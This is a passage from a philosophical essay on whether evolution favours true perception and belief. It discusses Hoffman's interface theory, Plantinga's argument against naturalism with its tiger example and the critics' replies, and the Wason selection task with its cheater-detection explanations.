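Hoffman draws a much broader conclusion, which he calls the interface theory of perception. He compares what we perceive to the desktop on a computer screen. Two files in the same folder may be in different places on the disk, and showing their real locations would get in the user's way. Hoffman thinks selection likewise gave us a simple display that guides action and hides what is really there. *Objects of consciousness*, which he wrote with Prakash, says that we should take our perceptions seriously but not literally. Someone who grabs a cobra will suffer for it, but this doesn't prove that reality contains anything resembling a cobra. *Interfacing consciousness* goes further and says the probability that an apple exists apart from our way of observing it is "almost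 certainly zero".

Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) offer mathematical support for the larger claim in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*. They ask whether structures in perception, such as order and symmetry, also exist in the world. According to Dalla Riva's 2026 preprint, *Between Interface and Truth*, they proved that payoffs for a single task almost never preserve such structures when the world has many states. In the frogs' pools, for example, payoffs don't preserve the order of the salt levels. Level 6 is saltier than level 2 and better for eggs, but level 10 is saltier than level 6 and worse for eggs.

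This shows that percepts tuned to one payoff need not copy the world's order, but it doesn't follow that the world lacks that order. In the frog example, the pools differ in saltiness, and the payoff frog fails to notice. Another commentary, the Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory*, argues similarly that our inability to detect X-rays is a limitation of our senses and doesn't make what we do see false. In places, Prakash and colleagues claim only that we have "no logical basis" for attributing shapes and colours to the objective world, which is a claim about missing evidence and much more modest than claiming a probability near zero.

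Even if percepts track only payoffs, they track something real. Whether a pool suits a frog's eggs is a fact, even though it depends on both the frog and the pool. In *Objects of consciousness*, Hoffman and Prakash call this point "well-taken" and allow that fitness can count as an aspect of objective reality. They can still reply that payoffs vary with the animal, its condition and its goals, so a percept of a payoff doesn't describe the world as it is independently of the animal. This reply defends the interface theory but does little to weaken the argument from natural selection, which requires true beliefs, because a belief about a payoff, such as "this pool will suit my eggs", can be true.

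Critics also object that Hoffman uses evolution to cast doubt on perception, though biologists learned about evolution by looking at fossils and animals. According to *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience*, he answers that the theorem follows from Universal Darwinism, an abstract description of selection that applies to anything that varies and reproduces. The theorem therefore assumes nothing about bones or DNA. But applying it to humans requires evidence that selection shaped us, and that evidence comes from perception. The abstract theorem alone doesn't answer this objection, which is a version of the general charge that evolutionary doubt is self-defeating.

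### When the frog also has to eat

Berke and colleagues accept that selection acts on percepts only through their effect on fitness, but they point out that animals use the same percepts for many purposes. Someone who sees a stick may want it for a fire or for self-defence. Perception also changes little with what people want or know. The stick looks the same whichever use the person has in mind, and in the Müller-Lyer illusion one of two equal lines looks longer even to people who have measured both.

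They suppose that their frog also eats fly larvae, and that the best larvae live in fresh water. In the earlier example, a pool's feeding payoff might then fall from 10 at salt level 1 to 1 at level 10. The payoff frog's colours don't help it find food, because blue and red pools both have an average feeding payoff of 5.5. The salt frog can choose a blue pool whenever there is one, and gets 6.75 on average. Over one search for a nest and one for food, the salt frog averages 12.75 and the payoff frog 12.7, so the payoff frog loses its advantage.

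With four percepts, a frog can do well at both choosing pools for its eggs and finding food. If it sees levels 1–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–10 as different colours, it gets 7.2 for eggs and 7.05 for food, or 14.25 in all. If it used all four percepts only to grade pools for eggs, it would get about 7.5 for eggs but still only 5.5 for food. The arrangement with the higher total is a rough scale of saltiness, even though selection rewarded only payoffs.

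Berke and colleagues ran evolutionary simulations with varying numbers of goals. As the number of independent goals rose, the difference between payoff-tuned and accurate percepts disappeared. Dalla Riva reports that when creatures in these simulations used the same percepts for several tasks, the fittest ones perceived accurately.

Berke and colleagues argue that an animal needs to know what a thing is worth for its present purpose. This is their reply to a possible defense of Hoffman's view, that percepts track the average payoff over all of an animal's goals. In the frog's case, pools at levels 1 and 7 both have an average payoff of 6 over the two tasks. A frog that perceived only the average would confuse them, even though level 1 is the best place to feed and one of the worst to lay eggs, while level 7 is good for eggs and poor for feeding.

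Hoffman and Singh had considered this possibility in 2012. They saw "no principled reason why" tuning percepts to several payoffs should make them accurate, and said that the question would stay open until somebody developed detailed models. Dalla Riva offers such a model. A task assigns a value *f*(*w*) to every state *w* of the world, and the animal has to estimate this value from its percept. For any two states, he defines

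σ²(*w*₁, *w*₂) = the average, over all tasks, of (*f*(*w*₁) − *f*(*w*₂))².

If this distance is zero, the two states are worth the same for every task that matters, and the animal loses nothing by seeing them as one. If the distance is above zero, merging them leads to mistakes. Dalla Riva proves that an animal with a single fixed set of percepts makes no avoidable mistakes exactly when the set merges only states whose distance is zero. For the frog that only lays eggs, levels 1 and 10 have a distance of zero. If the frog also feeds, and the two tasks are weighted equally, the distance becomes (0² + 9²)/2 = 40.5. The distance between levels 5 and 6 is then 0.5, so a frog with too few percepts to tell every level apart should merge those two first.

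Hoffman's result is then the special case in which the animal has only one task. New tasks can add to the distinctions an animal needs but never reduce them, although the animal may run out of percepts. Dalla Riva ran a simulation similar to Berke's, with 11 states but only two percepts, which are too few to tell all the states apart however strongly selection favours it. The average error fell sharply as the number of tasks per generation rose from one to two. With more tasks, it rose part of the way back and then levelled off.

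The model assumes that percepts stay fixed while the animal changes how it responds to them. If a hungry frog could see pools differently from a frog about to lay eggs, two percepts might be enough for each task. The model also shows only that the animal must *distinguish* certain states, not that its percepts resemble them. The frog with four percepts would do equally well with any four distinct colours, as long as it learned which colour went with which band. Hoffman can therefore keep his claim that percepts are icons, but he has to give up the claim that they hide the facts the animal's various tasks depend on.

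### Other reasons to perceive facts

The philosopher Manolo Martínez argued in *Usefulness drives representations to truth* (2019) that Hoffman's conclusion fails for creatures that have to combine several signals to work out a payoff. Suppose red mushrooms are edible on northern slopes and poisonous on southern ones, and white mushrooms are the reverse. An animal can't tell from colour or slope alone whether a mushroom is safe, so no single sense could classify it as "good" or "bad". Each sense has to supply a fact, and the animal has to use both facts to work out the payoff.

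Needs that change with the animal's condition have a similar effect. Dalla Riva quotes the psychologist Barton Anderson, who objected in 2015 that Hoffman's group had ignored how animals adjust their behaviour during their lifetimes. An animal that perceives that its salt level is wrong, but not whether it is too low or too high, can't tell whether to look for salt or fresh water.

Prakash and colleagues say that their theorem also covers payoffs that change over time, since both strategies face the same payoffs at any moment. This is true of the Fitness-only creature, which can recalculate because it knows how probable each state of the world is. The payoff frog cannot recalculate in this way. If a change in its biology made level 2 the best for eggs, it would see the best pools and the saltiest ones as the same colour, and it could not learn to tell them apart by sight. A frog that perceived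 saltiness could learn to prefer fresher pools. The reply therefore applies to the theorem but not to the percepts in the earlier games.

Controlling movement may require the most accurate perception. *The Requirement for Cognition, in an Equation* (2024) accepts that an animal can make simple choices between categories without an accurate model of its surroundings, but argues that controlling its own movement involves many graded choices. Each possible action depends on the animal judging its position correctly in some direction, so a distortion in any direction will eventually make an action fail. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), which discusses bees and bats, concludes that in such cases "fitness needs truth". A bat that misjudges where a moth is will miss it, whatever the moth is worth as food. This is a good reason to expect animals to perceive distances and directions accurately,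 but it doesn't extend to colours or tastes.

Selection therefore favours accurate percepts when the payoff rises or falls steadily with some quantity, or when an animal needs the same percepts for many tasks, for changing needs or for precise movement. The animal must also have the resources to maintain enough distinct percepts. Even then, its percepts are likely to be accurate only about features that affect what it does.

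### From percepts to beliefs

Hoffman's group has used the games to argue against the view that evolution gave us minds for finding the truth. *Fusions of Consciousness* quotes Fodor's remark that nothing in biology even suggests that cognition has a proper function other than arriving at true beliefs. It replies that the mathematics of evolution contradicts the assumption that perceiving the truth makes a creature fitter.

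But the games don't include beliefs. When the payoff frog sees a pool as blue, it might believe that the pool suits its eggs, which is true, or that all blue pools are equally salty, which is false. The simulation doesn't determine which, because the frog behaves the same either way. On Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs, we should attribute to the frog the belief about its eggs, because that belief is true, relevant to its interests and available through its senses. The payoff frog would then have few beliefs, and most of them would be true.

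The frog's percepts do limit what it can believe. If levels 1 and 10 look alike to it and it has no other evidence, it can't work out which is which, however well it reasons. People can get around such limits with other senses, instruments and other people's reports. A chemist, for example, can measure the salt in two pools that look identical. Inaccurate percepts therefore need not lead to inaccurate beliefs, but the simulations don't show whether people reason well enough to make good use of these means.

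Most of Dennett's everyday examples still hold even if perception is an interface. A person who believes that a branch will hold her weight has a belief about what she can do with the branch, and selection should favor accuracy in beliefs of that kind. The interface theory casts more doubt on beliefs about what the branch is like when nobody is using or observing it. If Hoffman were right about space and objects, "there is a branch above me" would be false as people ordinarily mean it, even though acting on it would keep them safe. The simulations don't establish that he is right, because they show only that a creature can do well without perceiving some of the facts.

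## A man who flees tigers because of false beliefs

A frog that perceives only payoffs lacks information, but it need not believe anything false. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga imagines a creature that survives even though most of its beliefs are false. His example is Paul, a prehistoric man who meets a hungry tiger. Paul runs away, as he should, but only because he thinks the tiger is a big friendly cat, wants to pet it, and believes that running away is the best way to pet it.

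Plantinga suggests several other explanations for why Paul runs. Paul might like the idea of being eaten but think this tiger unlikely to eat him, so he runs off to look for one that is more likely to. He might think the tiger is a recurring illusion and have resolved to run a mile whenever he sees it, to keep his weight down. Or he might think that he is about to run a 1,600-metre race and that the tiger is the starting signal.

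These stories work because a belief causes action only together with a desire, so an odd desire can make up for a false belief. Running from the tiger helps Paul's fitness as much as it would if he knew that tigers eat people. Rats' mistakes about food and people's inflated opinions of themselves are errors about particular subjects, but if Plantinga is right, a creature could behave sensibly while being wrong about nearly everything.

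### The argument against naturalism

Plantinga doesn't think that people are like Paul. He believes that God gave them reliable faculties, possibly by means of evolution. He uses Paul to attack *naturalism*, the view that there is no God or anything like God. His argument runs:

1. If naturalism and evolutionary theory are both true, the probability that human faculties are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate.
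2. Anyone who accepts both and sees this has a reason to stop trusting their own faculties.
3. That reason extends to every belief those faculties produce, including the belief in naturalism and evolution.
4. No argument can remove it, because one would have to trust the same faculties to follow the argument.
5. So nobody who understands all this can rationally accept naturalism and evolution together.

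Plantinga compares the naturalist to someone who buys a thermometer and then learns that the factory's owner hates technology and makes some of his instruments unreliable. The buyer can't say how likely her thermometer is to be faulty, but she would be unwise to trust it.

The opening claim matters most for the argument from natural selection. If it is true, selection without God's guidance gives us no reason to expect mostly true beliefs. Plantinga supports it with a rough calculation. Let *R* be the claim that our faculties are reliable, and *C* the claim that the content of our beliefs, meaning what they are about, affects our behaviour. Assuming naturalism and evolution throughout, he estimates

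P(*R*) = P(*R* | *C*) × P(*C*) + P(*R* | not-*C*) × P(not-*C*) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41.

Plantinga thinks not-*C* is likely because most naturalists hold that a belief is a structure in the brain. Its neurons make muscles contract through their connections and firing rates, and he thinks they would do the same if the structure had meant something else. When a ball breaks a window, he says, its being a birthday present plays no part (a comparison discussed in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, Boudry and Vlerick, 2014). If content has no more influence than that, selection can't favour true content over false.

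The example of Paul has surprisingly little effect on this result. His beliefs influence what he does, so he belongs under *C*, where Plantinga generously puts the probability of reliable faculties at 0.9. The total falls below a half because Plantinga thinks the content of beliefs probably doesn't affect behavior. In a note he says that the estimates can change considerably without much effect on the outcome, but one of his own alternatives makes *C* and not-*C* equally likely, which raises the total to 0.55 and makes reliable faculties more likely than not. Plantinga can still fall back on the claim that nobody can estimate the probability.

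### A thousand beliefs, each as likely false as true

A materialist can reply that a belief's content is a complicated physical arrangement in the brain, so content does affect behaviour. Plantinga answers that the arrangement will cause the same behaviour whether the belief is true or false. He concludes that each belief has about a 0.5 chance of being true. If a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, the probability that at least three-quarters of them are true is then less than 10⁻⁵⁸. For a single faculty with 100 beliefs, it is less than one in a million.

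The arithmetic is right, but both assumptions are doubtful. Beliefs from the same faculty tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose Paul's eyes are equally likely to be good, making 95 per cent of his beliefs true, or bad, making 5 per cent true. Each belief, taken alone, still has a 0.5 chance of being true, but the probability that at least three-quarters of 1,000 beliefs are true is now about half.

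Boudry and Vlerick's mushroom example shows what is wrong with the 0.5. A man who believes that a mushroom is safe will eat it whether or not he is right, but if he is wrong he may die, so the truth of the belief affects his fitness even though it does not affect his behaviour. Suppose that 100 men eat mushrooms they believe to be safe, and half of them are right. If 40 of the 50 who are wrong die, then 50 of the 60 survivors held a true belief. Of 1,000 independent beliefs that each had this five-in-six chance of being true, at least three-quarters would almost certainly be true.

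### Fitelson and Sober's objections

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, object that Plantinga treats every system of beliefs he can imagine as one that selection might have favoured. Zebras don't defend themselves against lions with machine guns because no zebra was ever born with one, not because running works better. Similarly, selection could have spread Paul's strange beliefs only if some of our ancestors had been disposed to form them, and Fitelson and Sober see no reason to think Plantinga could show this.

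They also deny that beliefs with no influence on behaviour would probably be false. In some human populations, people who resist malaria also tend to have anaemia. Neither condition causes the other; a single gene produces both. Similarly, the brain event that makes a man run might also produce his belief that a tiger is near. The belief would then be true even though it didn't help him escape. Nobody can tell in advance how often this would happen, so Plantinga's figure of 0.2 has little support.

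Fitelson and Sober prefer to estimate reliability separately for each subject. They say it would be no surprise if evolved creatures were good at practical matters and worse at philosophy, theology and theoretical science. They add that a good theory can assign a low probability to a long list of facts. If it assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of 500 independent facts, the probability of all 500 together is less than 0.01.

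Some of their objections concern an earlier argument of Plantinga's, which aimed to show that naturalism and evolution are probably false. He had treated *R* as nearly certain, and naturalism with evolution as about as likely in advance as traditional theism. If those are the only two serious possibilities, each has a probability of about a half. But if *R* is unlikely on one of them, the overall probability of *R* can't be close to 1. For example, if *R* has a probability of 0.2 given naturalism with evolution and 1 given theism, its overall probability is only 0.6. In *Probability and defeaters* (2003), Plantinga admitted a different mistake in the earlier argument. He had confused the probability of *R* by itself with its probability given our background knowledge, but he maintained that the main argument was unaffected.

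Fitelson and Sober also point out that improbable things happen. Someone who draws the seven of diamonds, a 1-in-52 chance, shouldn't conclude that the pack was unusual if she has good evidence that it was ordinary. Likewise, we have plenty of evidence that the human mind evolved, even if evolution was unlikely to produce reliable minds. This is a good answer to Plantinga's earlier argument, but he can defend his main one by replying that a person who has lost confidence in her faculties can't rely on them to collect the evidence.

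### Paul's later encounters

The best reply to the tiger story is that people use the same belief in many situations. Suppose Paul finds fresh tiger tracks at a waterhole. A neighbour who thinks tigers are dangerous drinks somewhere else. Paul, who would love to pet a tiger, follows the tracks. He will run when he sees the animal, but he will meet more tigers than his neighbour does, and at closer range.

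That evening a tiger comes near the camp, where Paul's small daughter is playing. The neighbour picks up his child and reaches for a burning branch. Paul sees no need to protect his daughter from a friendly cat, so he runs away alone, believing that this is how to pet it. If the tiger kills her, his escape has done little for his fitness.

The next day Paul tries to catch a rabbit. If he believes that running away is the way to get hold of any animal, he will go hungry. If he believes this only about tigers, he has to keep believing it even though he has run from many tigers and never touched one.

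Plantinga's other versions have similar problems. A man who thinks the tiger is an illusion has no reason to run away from it rather than through it. The man who thinks he is running a 1,600-metre race will stop at that distance, wherever the tiger is. The man who hopes to be eaten will go looking for predators, and he may eventually find one that he believes will eat him.

Plantinga could repair each story by adding more beliefs. Paul might also believe that tracks bring bad luck, and that one should always carry a child while petting a cat. But each addition covers only one kind of situation and may cause trouble in others. To take an invented figure, if a false belief and its odd desire lead to the right action in half of all new kinds of situation, the chance that they work in all of ten new kinds is about 1 in 1,000. The belief that tigers kill people, together with an ordinary wish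 to live, works in all ten without additions. The frog's payoff-tuned colours lost their advantage for the same reason once the frog also had to find food.

For Paul's children to be as lucky, the way of forming beliefs they inherited from him would also have to give them false beliefs about wolves, rivers and snakes, each paired with a desire that happened to make them act safely despite the error. Plantinga does not describe any mechanism that could do this.

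He points out that animals can escape from predators without having any beliefs. Boudry and Vlerick agree, since bacteria survive without them. But they argue that once a lineage relies on beliefs to guide its actions, it needs those beliefs to be roughly true. Similarly, most organisms don't need wings, but a bird that depends on flight does.

The reply from repeated use is strong for beliefs that guide many different actions, but weaker for beliefs that people seldom act on or use for only one purpose, such as flattering opinions of their own kindness.

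### A world full of witches

Plantinga recognises that it is easier to invent a false belief behind one action than to make nearly all of a man's beliefs both false and useful. He therefore suggests that Paul makes the same mistake about everything. Perhaps Paul thinks that all the plants and animals around him are witches, and can think of them only as witches. He believes that this witch has ripe fruit, while his neighbour believes that this tree has ripe fruit. Plantinga counts Paul's belief as false because there are no witches. But Paul picks the same fruit and avoids the same tigers as his neighbour, and he protects his daughter, so further encounters won't expose the error.

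Fitelson and Sober's point about available variants also applies here, but it is weaker than it is against the example of the man who runs away from tigers in order to pet them. Many people have believed in spirits in trees and animals, so their brains could evidently produce such ideas. But this doesn't show that anyone has been unable to think of a tree as anything but a witch.

Paul also has to be right about a great deal. He must know which of the things he calls witches bear fruit and which bite, and when the fruit is ripe. Thinking of them all as witches probably doesn't make all these beliefs false. The philosopher Keith Donnellan argued in 1966 that a speaker can use a description to pick out something it doesn't fit. A guest who says that the man drinking a martini looks happy may be right about that man even if he is drinking water. If Paul's thoughts work the same way, he is right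 that the thing in front of him has ripe fruit and wrong only in thinking that it is a witch.

His reasoning may also be excellent. If he has eaten red fruit from many witches without harm, he can sensibly expect the next red fruit to be safe. The witch example therefore counts more against the claim that selection produces true beliefs than against the claim that it produces good reasoners.

It is also unclear what would make Paul's idea an idea of a *witch*. If he applies it to everything and it never affects how he acts or what he expects, we might as well translate it as "thing", and then his beliefs are true. If it does affect him, for example by making him leave gifts for trees so they won't curse him, he behaves differently from his neighbour, and selection can act on the difference. Plantinga could reply that the idea gets its meaning from its connections to Paul's other ideas, such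 as magic, that never influence his behaviour either. Assessing that reply requires an account of how brain states come to mean anything.

### How behaviour limits what a belief can be about

Law (2012), in *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, argues that a brain state can't have just any content. If a state, together with a strong desire for water, typically makes a man walk five miles south, it is much more likely to be the belief that there is water five miles south than the belief that there is water five miles north. If the only water he can reach is to the south, he survives, and his belief is probably true. Law concludes that selection will favour true beliefs even if their content has no causal influence of its own, because the states that produce successful behaviour will tend to have true content.

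Boudry and Vlerick make a similar point about a pocket calculator. If somebody swaps the labels on the 3 and 4 keys, the key now labeled 4 still enters a 3, because what the key stands for depends on its connections inside the machine. They accuse Plantinga of treating the content of a belief like the printed label when he supposes that the same brain state might have meant something very different.

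Law's example includes a strong desire for water, however, whereas Plantinga varies the desire along with the belief. Law's reply therefore applies to Paul only if behaviour also limits what people can desire. This seems reasonable, since a state that has never led anyone to reach for an animal is unlikely to be a desire to pet one. But such a limit makes Paul's strange beliefs and desires unlikely rather than impossible, and Law offers the link between content and behaviour only as a plausible suggestion.

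### Millikan's account of content

The philosopher Ruth Millikan links content to evolution more closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes her theory among others on which what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Those functions are usually what selection favoured the systems for. DeLancey, in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, explains that Millikan looks at how an animal uses a signal rather than at what sets it off. Nervous animals often give alarm calls when nothing is there. The call still means danger, because running for cover at the sound of it helped their ancestors only when there was danger.

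Paul's state makes him run, and such states helped his ancestors survive when a dangerous animal was near. On Millikan's view, it therefore means something like "dangerous animal here", even if Plantinga describes it in terms of cats and petting. The same reasoning applies to the witches. If one of Paul's ideas has guided climbing and fruit-picking, and has succeeded because trees were there, it is an idea of a tree.

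So our ancestors can't have been wrong about everything. If a kind of state had never helped anyone by corresponding to the facts, it would have no content of this sort, and so would not be a belief. Dennett would also reject the story about petting, arguing that Paul's behaviour makes better sense if he fears tigers. But Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, considers natural design more basic than the intentional stance. She thinks that most contents are definite within fairly narrow limits, and that when we attribute a belief we are guessing what selection or learning has produced.

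Millikan also wrote *It is likely misbelief never has a function*, a commentary in the same journal issue as McKay and Dennett's article. She responds to Stich's remark that natural selection "does not care about truth" by pointing out that, by that standard, it "does not care about" digesting food or pumping blood either, yet selection favoured stomachs because they digest food. In her view, acquiring knowledge is likewise a main function of our cognitive systems. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that selection for reproduction excludes selection for true belief, since a trait can improve reproduction *by* producing true beliefs.

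But a thing can have a function and usually fail at it. Millikan's example is a barnacle that sweeps its foot through the water 110 times without success and catches a tiny meal on the next sweep. Similarly, a way of forming beliefs could have truth as its function even if fewer than 1 per cent of the beliefs it produced were true. Lecture notes from the University of Houston raise the same objection to her theory, that belief mechanisms don't guarantee truth any more than stomachs guarantee nourishment. The guarantee also applies only to the past. If an experimenter fed frogs only pellets that looked like flies, all their signals for "fly" could be false and still mean "fly".

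A critic may also complain that Millikan has built the conclusion into her definition of content. This is partly fair, because anyone who doubts that our ancestors' mental states corresponded to the world can equally doubt that those states had content in her sense. Her theory has other support, though, because it explains how a state can be false, which is difficult for a theory on which a state means whatever causes it. Plantinga's opening claim is also about how likely reliable faculties are *if* naturalism and evolution are true. A naturalist assessing that claim may use whatever theory of content fits best with naturalism, without first proving that her own faculties are reliable.

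Plantinga rejected Millikan's theory. According to a draft of Law's paper on Skeptic Ink (2010), Plantinga argued that neither her account of content nor several rival accounts would make reliable faculties probable. Millikan replied in *Troubles with Plantinga's Reading of Millikan* (2012). In *Millikan's Reply to Plantinga*, exapologist (2012) summarises her complaint as a charge that Plantinga had severely misread her.

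### Everyday, scientific and religious beliefs

Even if selection gave our ancestors true beliefs about tigers, it may not have done the same for their beliefs about gods. Plantinga quotes an 1881 letter in which Darwin doubted whether anyone could trust the convictions of a mind that had developed from the minds of lower animals. In a note, Plantinga adds that, according to two of his critics, Darwin probably meant religious and philosophical convictions rather than everyday beliefs, such as where the teapot is.

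Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins developed this distinction in papers published in 2012 and 2015. They ask whether explaining how a belief helped people reproduce requires mentioning that it was true. *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism* (Boucher 2020) sets out their reasoning. The belief that there is a tree ahead helps a runner because there is a tree ahead. But the leading evolutionary explanations of religion refer to things like social cohesion, and work equally well whether or not gods exist. Griffiths and Wilkins conclude that evolution supports everyday beliefs and undermines religious ones, unless believers have independent evidence for them.

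They defend science indirectly. They argue that everyday observation and reasoning are good enough to show that some methods of investigation work better than others, and that scientists can then use the better methods to correct everyday ideas. They don't claim that selection favoured scientific beliefs directly, since knowing the age of the Earth didn't help our ancestors survive.

Boudry and Vlerick use a similar argument against Plantinga's claim that naturalism defeats itself. They say he wrongly assumes that any doubt about the foundations of knowledge undermines all of it. People can begin with moderate confidence in their senses and increase it by comparing results, using instruments and checking one another's work. Evolutionary theory is an example, because it overturned the intuitive idea that each species has a fixed essence. Plantinga would call this circular, since scientists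 have to trust their faculties to read their instruments. That objection is reasonable if the doubt covers every faculty at once, but it has less force if there was never a good reason for such general doubt, and his calculation doesn't provide one.

Griffiths and Wilkins accept that people make mistakes in everyday thinking. By their standard, an animal tracks truth as well as possible when it gets all the useful truth its resources allow and makes only the mistakes it must risk to get it. Boucher objects that such an animal may not get much truth. An animal that takes every shadow for a predator can have a system whose function is to detect predators and still be wrong most of the time. He therefore thinks Griffiths and Wilkins have shown at most that our everyday beliefs come from systems whose function is to find the truth, not that those systems usually succeed. Stich's rats raise the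 same difficulty.

### Fodor's later view

In 1981 Fodor claimed that evolving organisms must know the elements of logic or die. By the time he answered Plantinga in *Is Science Biologically Possible?* (1998), he thought that evolutionary theory gave no reason to expect either mostly true or mostly false beliefs. His reason was that too little is known about how human thought evolved, including which other kinds of mind were available for selection. Fitelson and Sober refer to a 1997 version of the paper when they make their point about zebras.

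Fodor still believed that people know a good deal and that science has discovered many truths. But he thought we should believe a scientific theory because of the evidence for it, and that this evidence had never depended on a story about our ancestors. This is consistent with his remark that nothing in biology suggests cognition is for anything other than true belief. He was denying that biology counts against the truth of our beliefs, but he did not claim that biology establishes it.

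Fodor also came to doubt the kind of explanation that Millikan relies on. In *Against Darwinism*, he accepts that frogs benefit from eating flies and that snapping at them is plausibly an adaptation, but he is sceptical that we can learn from the history of selection what the snap is *for*. In a pond where nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly, frogs that snapped at flies and frogs that snapped at small dark things would have left equally many young. When a pellet goes past, the frog's signal is false if it means "fly" but true if it means "small dark thing". Millikan can reply that flies fed the frog's ancestors and pellets did not, but Fodor's doubt is a reason to be cautious about using evolutionary history to count an animal's true beliefs.

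Fodor's later position is more defensible. In 1981 he inferred from organisms' survival that they know logic, but his later reply to Plantinga leaves open how well they reason. On that later view, we find out whether people know the elements of logic by giving them a logical problem.

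## Students who turn over the wrong cards

Psychologists have studied the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966, more than any other logical problem. Stich describes a typical version in *Is Man a Rational Animal?* Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, C, 5 and 4. Participants must choose only the cards they need to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other.

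Only a card with a vowel and an even number would make the claim false, so the right cards are those that could turn out to be of this kind:

| Side facing up | Could this card make the claim false? |
|---|---|
| E | Yes, if the number on the back is even |
| C | No, because the claim is only about vowels |
| 5 | No, because an odd number is allowed with any letter |
| 4 | Yes, if the letter on the back is a vowel |

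The answer is therefore E and 4. Most people choose the E, but many also choose the 5, and a large majority leave out the 4.

Stich reports that only 5 of 128 university students solved a version with shapes. Each of four cards had one half masked. The students had to say which masks they needed to remove to find out whether all of these cards with a circle on the left also had one on the right. They needed to unmask the card showing a circle on the left and the card showing no circle on the right. Some students who had chosen only the first card then unmasked both and found a circle under each mask. Many of them agreed that the second card made the claim false, but still insisted that they had not needed to unmask it.

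Their reaction makes it unlikely that they had simply misunderstood the question. But when the experimenters used envelopes and asked whether every sealed one had a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people got the answer right. The correct choices were the sealed envelope and the one without the stamp, for the same reason as before. People who reasoned by a general rule of logic should do about equally well on both problems, so the difference is a problem for Fodor's early claim that evolved creatures must know the elements of logic.

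Everyday objects alone don't make the task easy. When Richard Griggs and James Cox gave the envelope problem to American students in 1982, the students did no better than with letters and numbers, apparently because they had never come across such a postal rule. They did much better when they had to check whether customers in a bar were breaking the law on under-age drinking. In *Rethinking Rationality*, Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet put the usual success rate at about 75 per cent for the bar problem and 25 per cent for letters and numbers.

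### Looking for cheats

In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) proposed an evolutionary explanation, which Cosmides and Tooby (1992) developed further in *Cognitive Adaptations for Social Exchange*. They argue that natural selection has given people a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats, and that people solve the versions of the task that trigger this mechanism.

Their reasoning begins with Robert Trivers's work on the exchange of favours. Suppose a hunter with more meat than he can eat gives some to a starving neighbour and, to use invented figures, loses 1 unit of fitness while the neighbour gains 5. If the neighbour returns the favour another day, each ends up 4 units better off. But a neighbour who never returns it keeps all 5 units, and the hunter is left 1 unit worse off. Exchange can therefore last only if people can tell who fails to return favours and stop helping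 them.

Cosmides and Tooby sorted earlier experiments with realistic rules by whether the rule was a *social contract*, which allows people a benefit only if they meet some requirement. Social contracts made the task substantially easier in all 16 experiments that used them. Other realistic rules made it substantially easier in 3 of 19 experiments, slightly easier in 2 and no easier in 14.

Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug tested the idea in 1992 with the rule that anyone who stays overnight in a mountain hut must bring a bundle of firewood. Some people imagined they were a guard checking whether hikers had broken the rule. Others imagined they were a visitor trying to find out whether the hut had such a rule. The right answer for both groups was to check the hiker who stayed overnight and the hiker who brought no wood. The guards were right 89 per cent of the time and the visitors 53 per cent,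 as the theory predicts. But the visitors did about twice as well as people usually do with letters and numbers, so looking for cheats can't be the only thing that helps.

A second experiment by Gigerenzer and Hug bears more directly on whether people use logic. The rule was that an employee who works on the weekend gets a day off during the week. About 75 per cent of those who took the employee's side checked the colleague who had worked on the weekend and the one who had not had a day off, the logically correct answer. But over 60 per cent of those who took the employer's side checked the colleague who had *not* worked on the weekend and the one who *had* taken a day off. An employer has good reason to look for people who take days off they haven't earned, but such people don't break the rule as stated, which gives weekend workers a day off without denying one to anybody else. People seem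 to have looked for whoever might be cheating them, whether or not that was the logical choice.

Cosmides and Tooby also predicted that people would be worse at finding altruists. Anyone who regularly gave without receiving would have left fewer children, so our ancestors would rarely have met such people and would have gained little from a mechanism for spotting them. In one story a ruthless chief promises cassava root to four starving men if they have their faces tattooed. When people had to find out whether the chief had cheated anyone, 74 per cent correctly checked the man with the tattoo and the man who got no food. When they had to find out whether he had been generous, only 28 per cent correctly checked the man with no tattoo and the man who got food. The comparison is not quite fair, because even the generosity version said the chief would probably cheat, which may have led some people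 to look for cheating.

### Other explanations

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak argued in 1985 that people learn general rules about permission and obligation as they grow up, and use them to solve these problems. This fits the drinking-age problem better than an explanation based on exchanging favours, since an underage drinker breaks the law but has not failed to return a favour. The psychologist Denise Cummins replied that children reason about what is allowed from an early age, and that there is little evidence they learn to do so. She proposed that people have an inborn mechanism for such reasoning, which evolved because animals that live in a hierarchy need to know what higher-ranking animals will let them do.

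*A cheater-detection module?* also questions the usual evolutionary interpretation. It notes that people usually fail when testing a description ("if P, then Q") and succeed when enforcing a requirement ("if P, then *must* Q"). Someone testing the claim about vowels has to work out what would make it false, whereas a doorman takes the drinking law for granted and only has to find people who may be breaking it. At the mountain hut, the guard was likewise enforcing a rule while the visitor was testing a description, so their results don't show whether cheating or enforcement explains the difference.

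Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto offered a more general explanation in 1995. They argued that people choose the cards that seem relevant given how they understand the statement, and usually stop there. A card seems more relevant the more they expect to learn from it and the less effort they need to see why it matters. The claim about vowels makes people think of cards with a vowel and an odd number, so they choose the E and often the 5. A law against under-age drinking makes them think of a teenager with a beer, so they check the beer drinker and the teenager.

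If this is right, people should also succeed when nobody is cheating, as long as the exception to the rule is easy to think of and worth knowing about. In one experiment, a machine that printed cards was supposed to put an E on the back of every card with a 6, but had sometimes put a different letter. A repairman said it was now working properly, and participants had to choose which cards to turn over to check. Nobody in the story was cheating, but it drew attention to cards with a 6 and the wrong letter, and in the easiest version more than half of the participants chose correctly.

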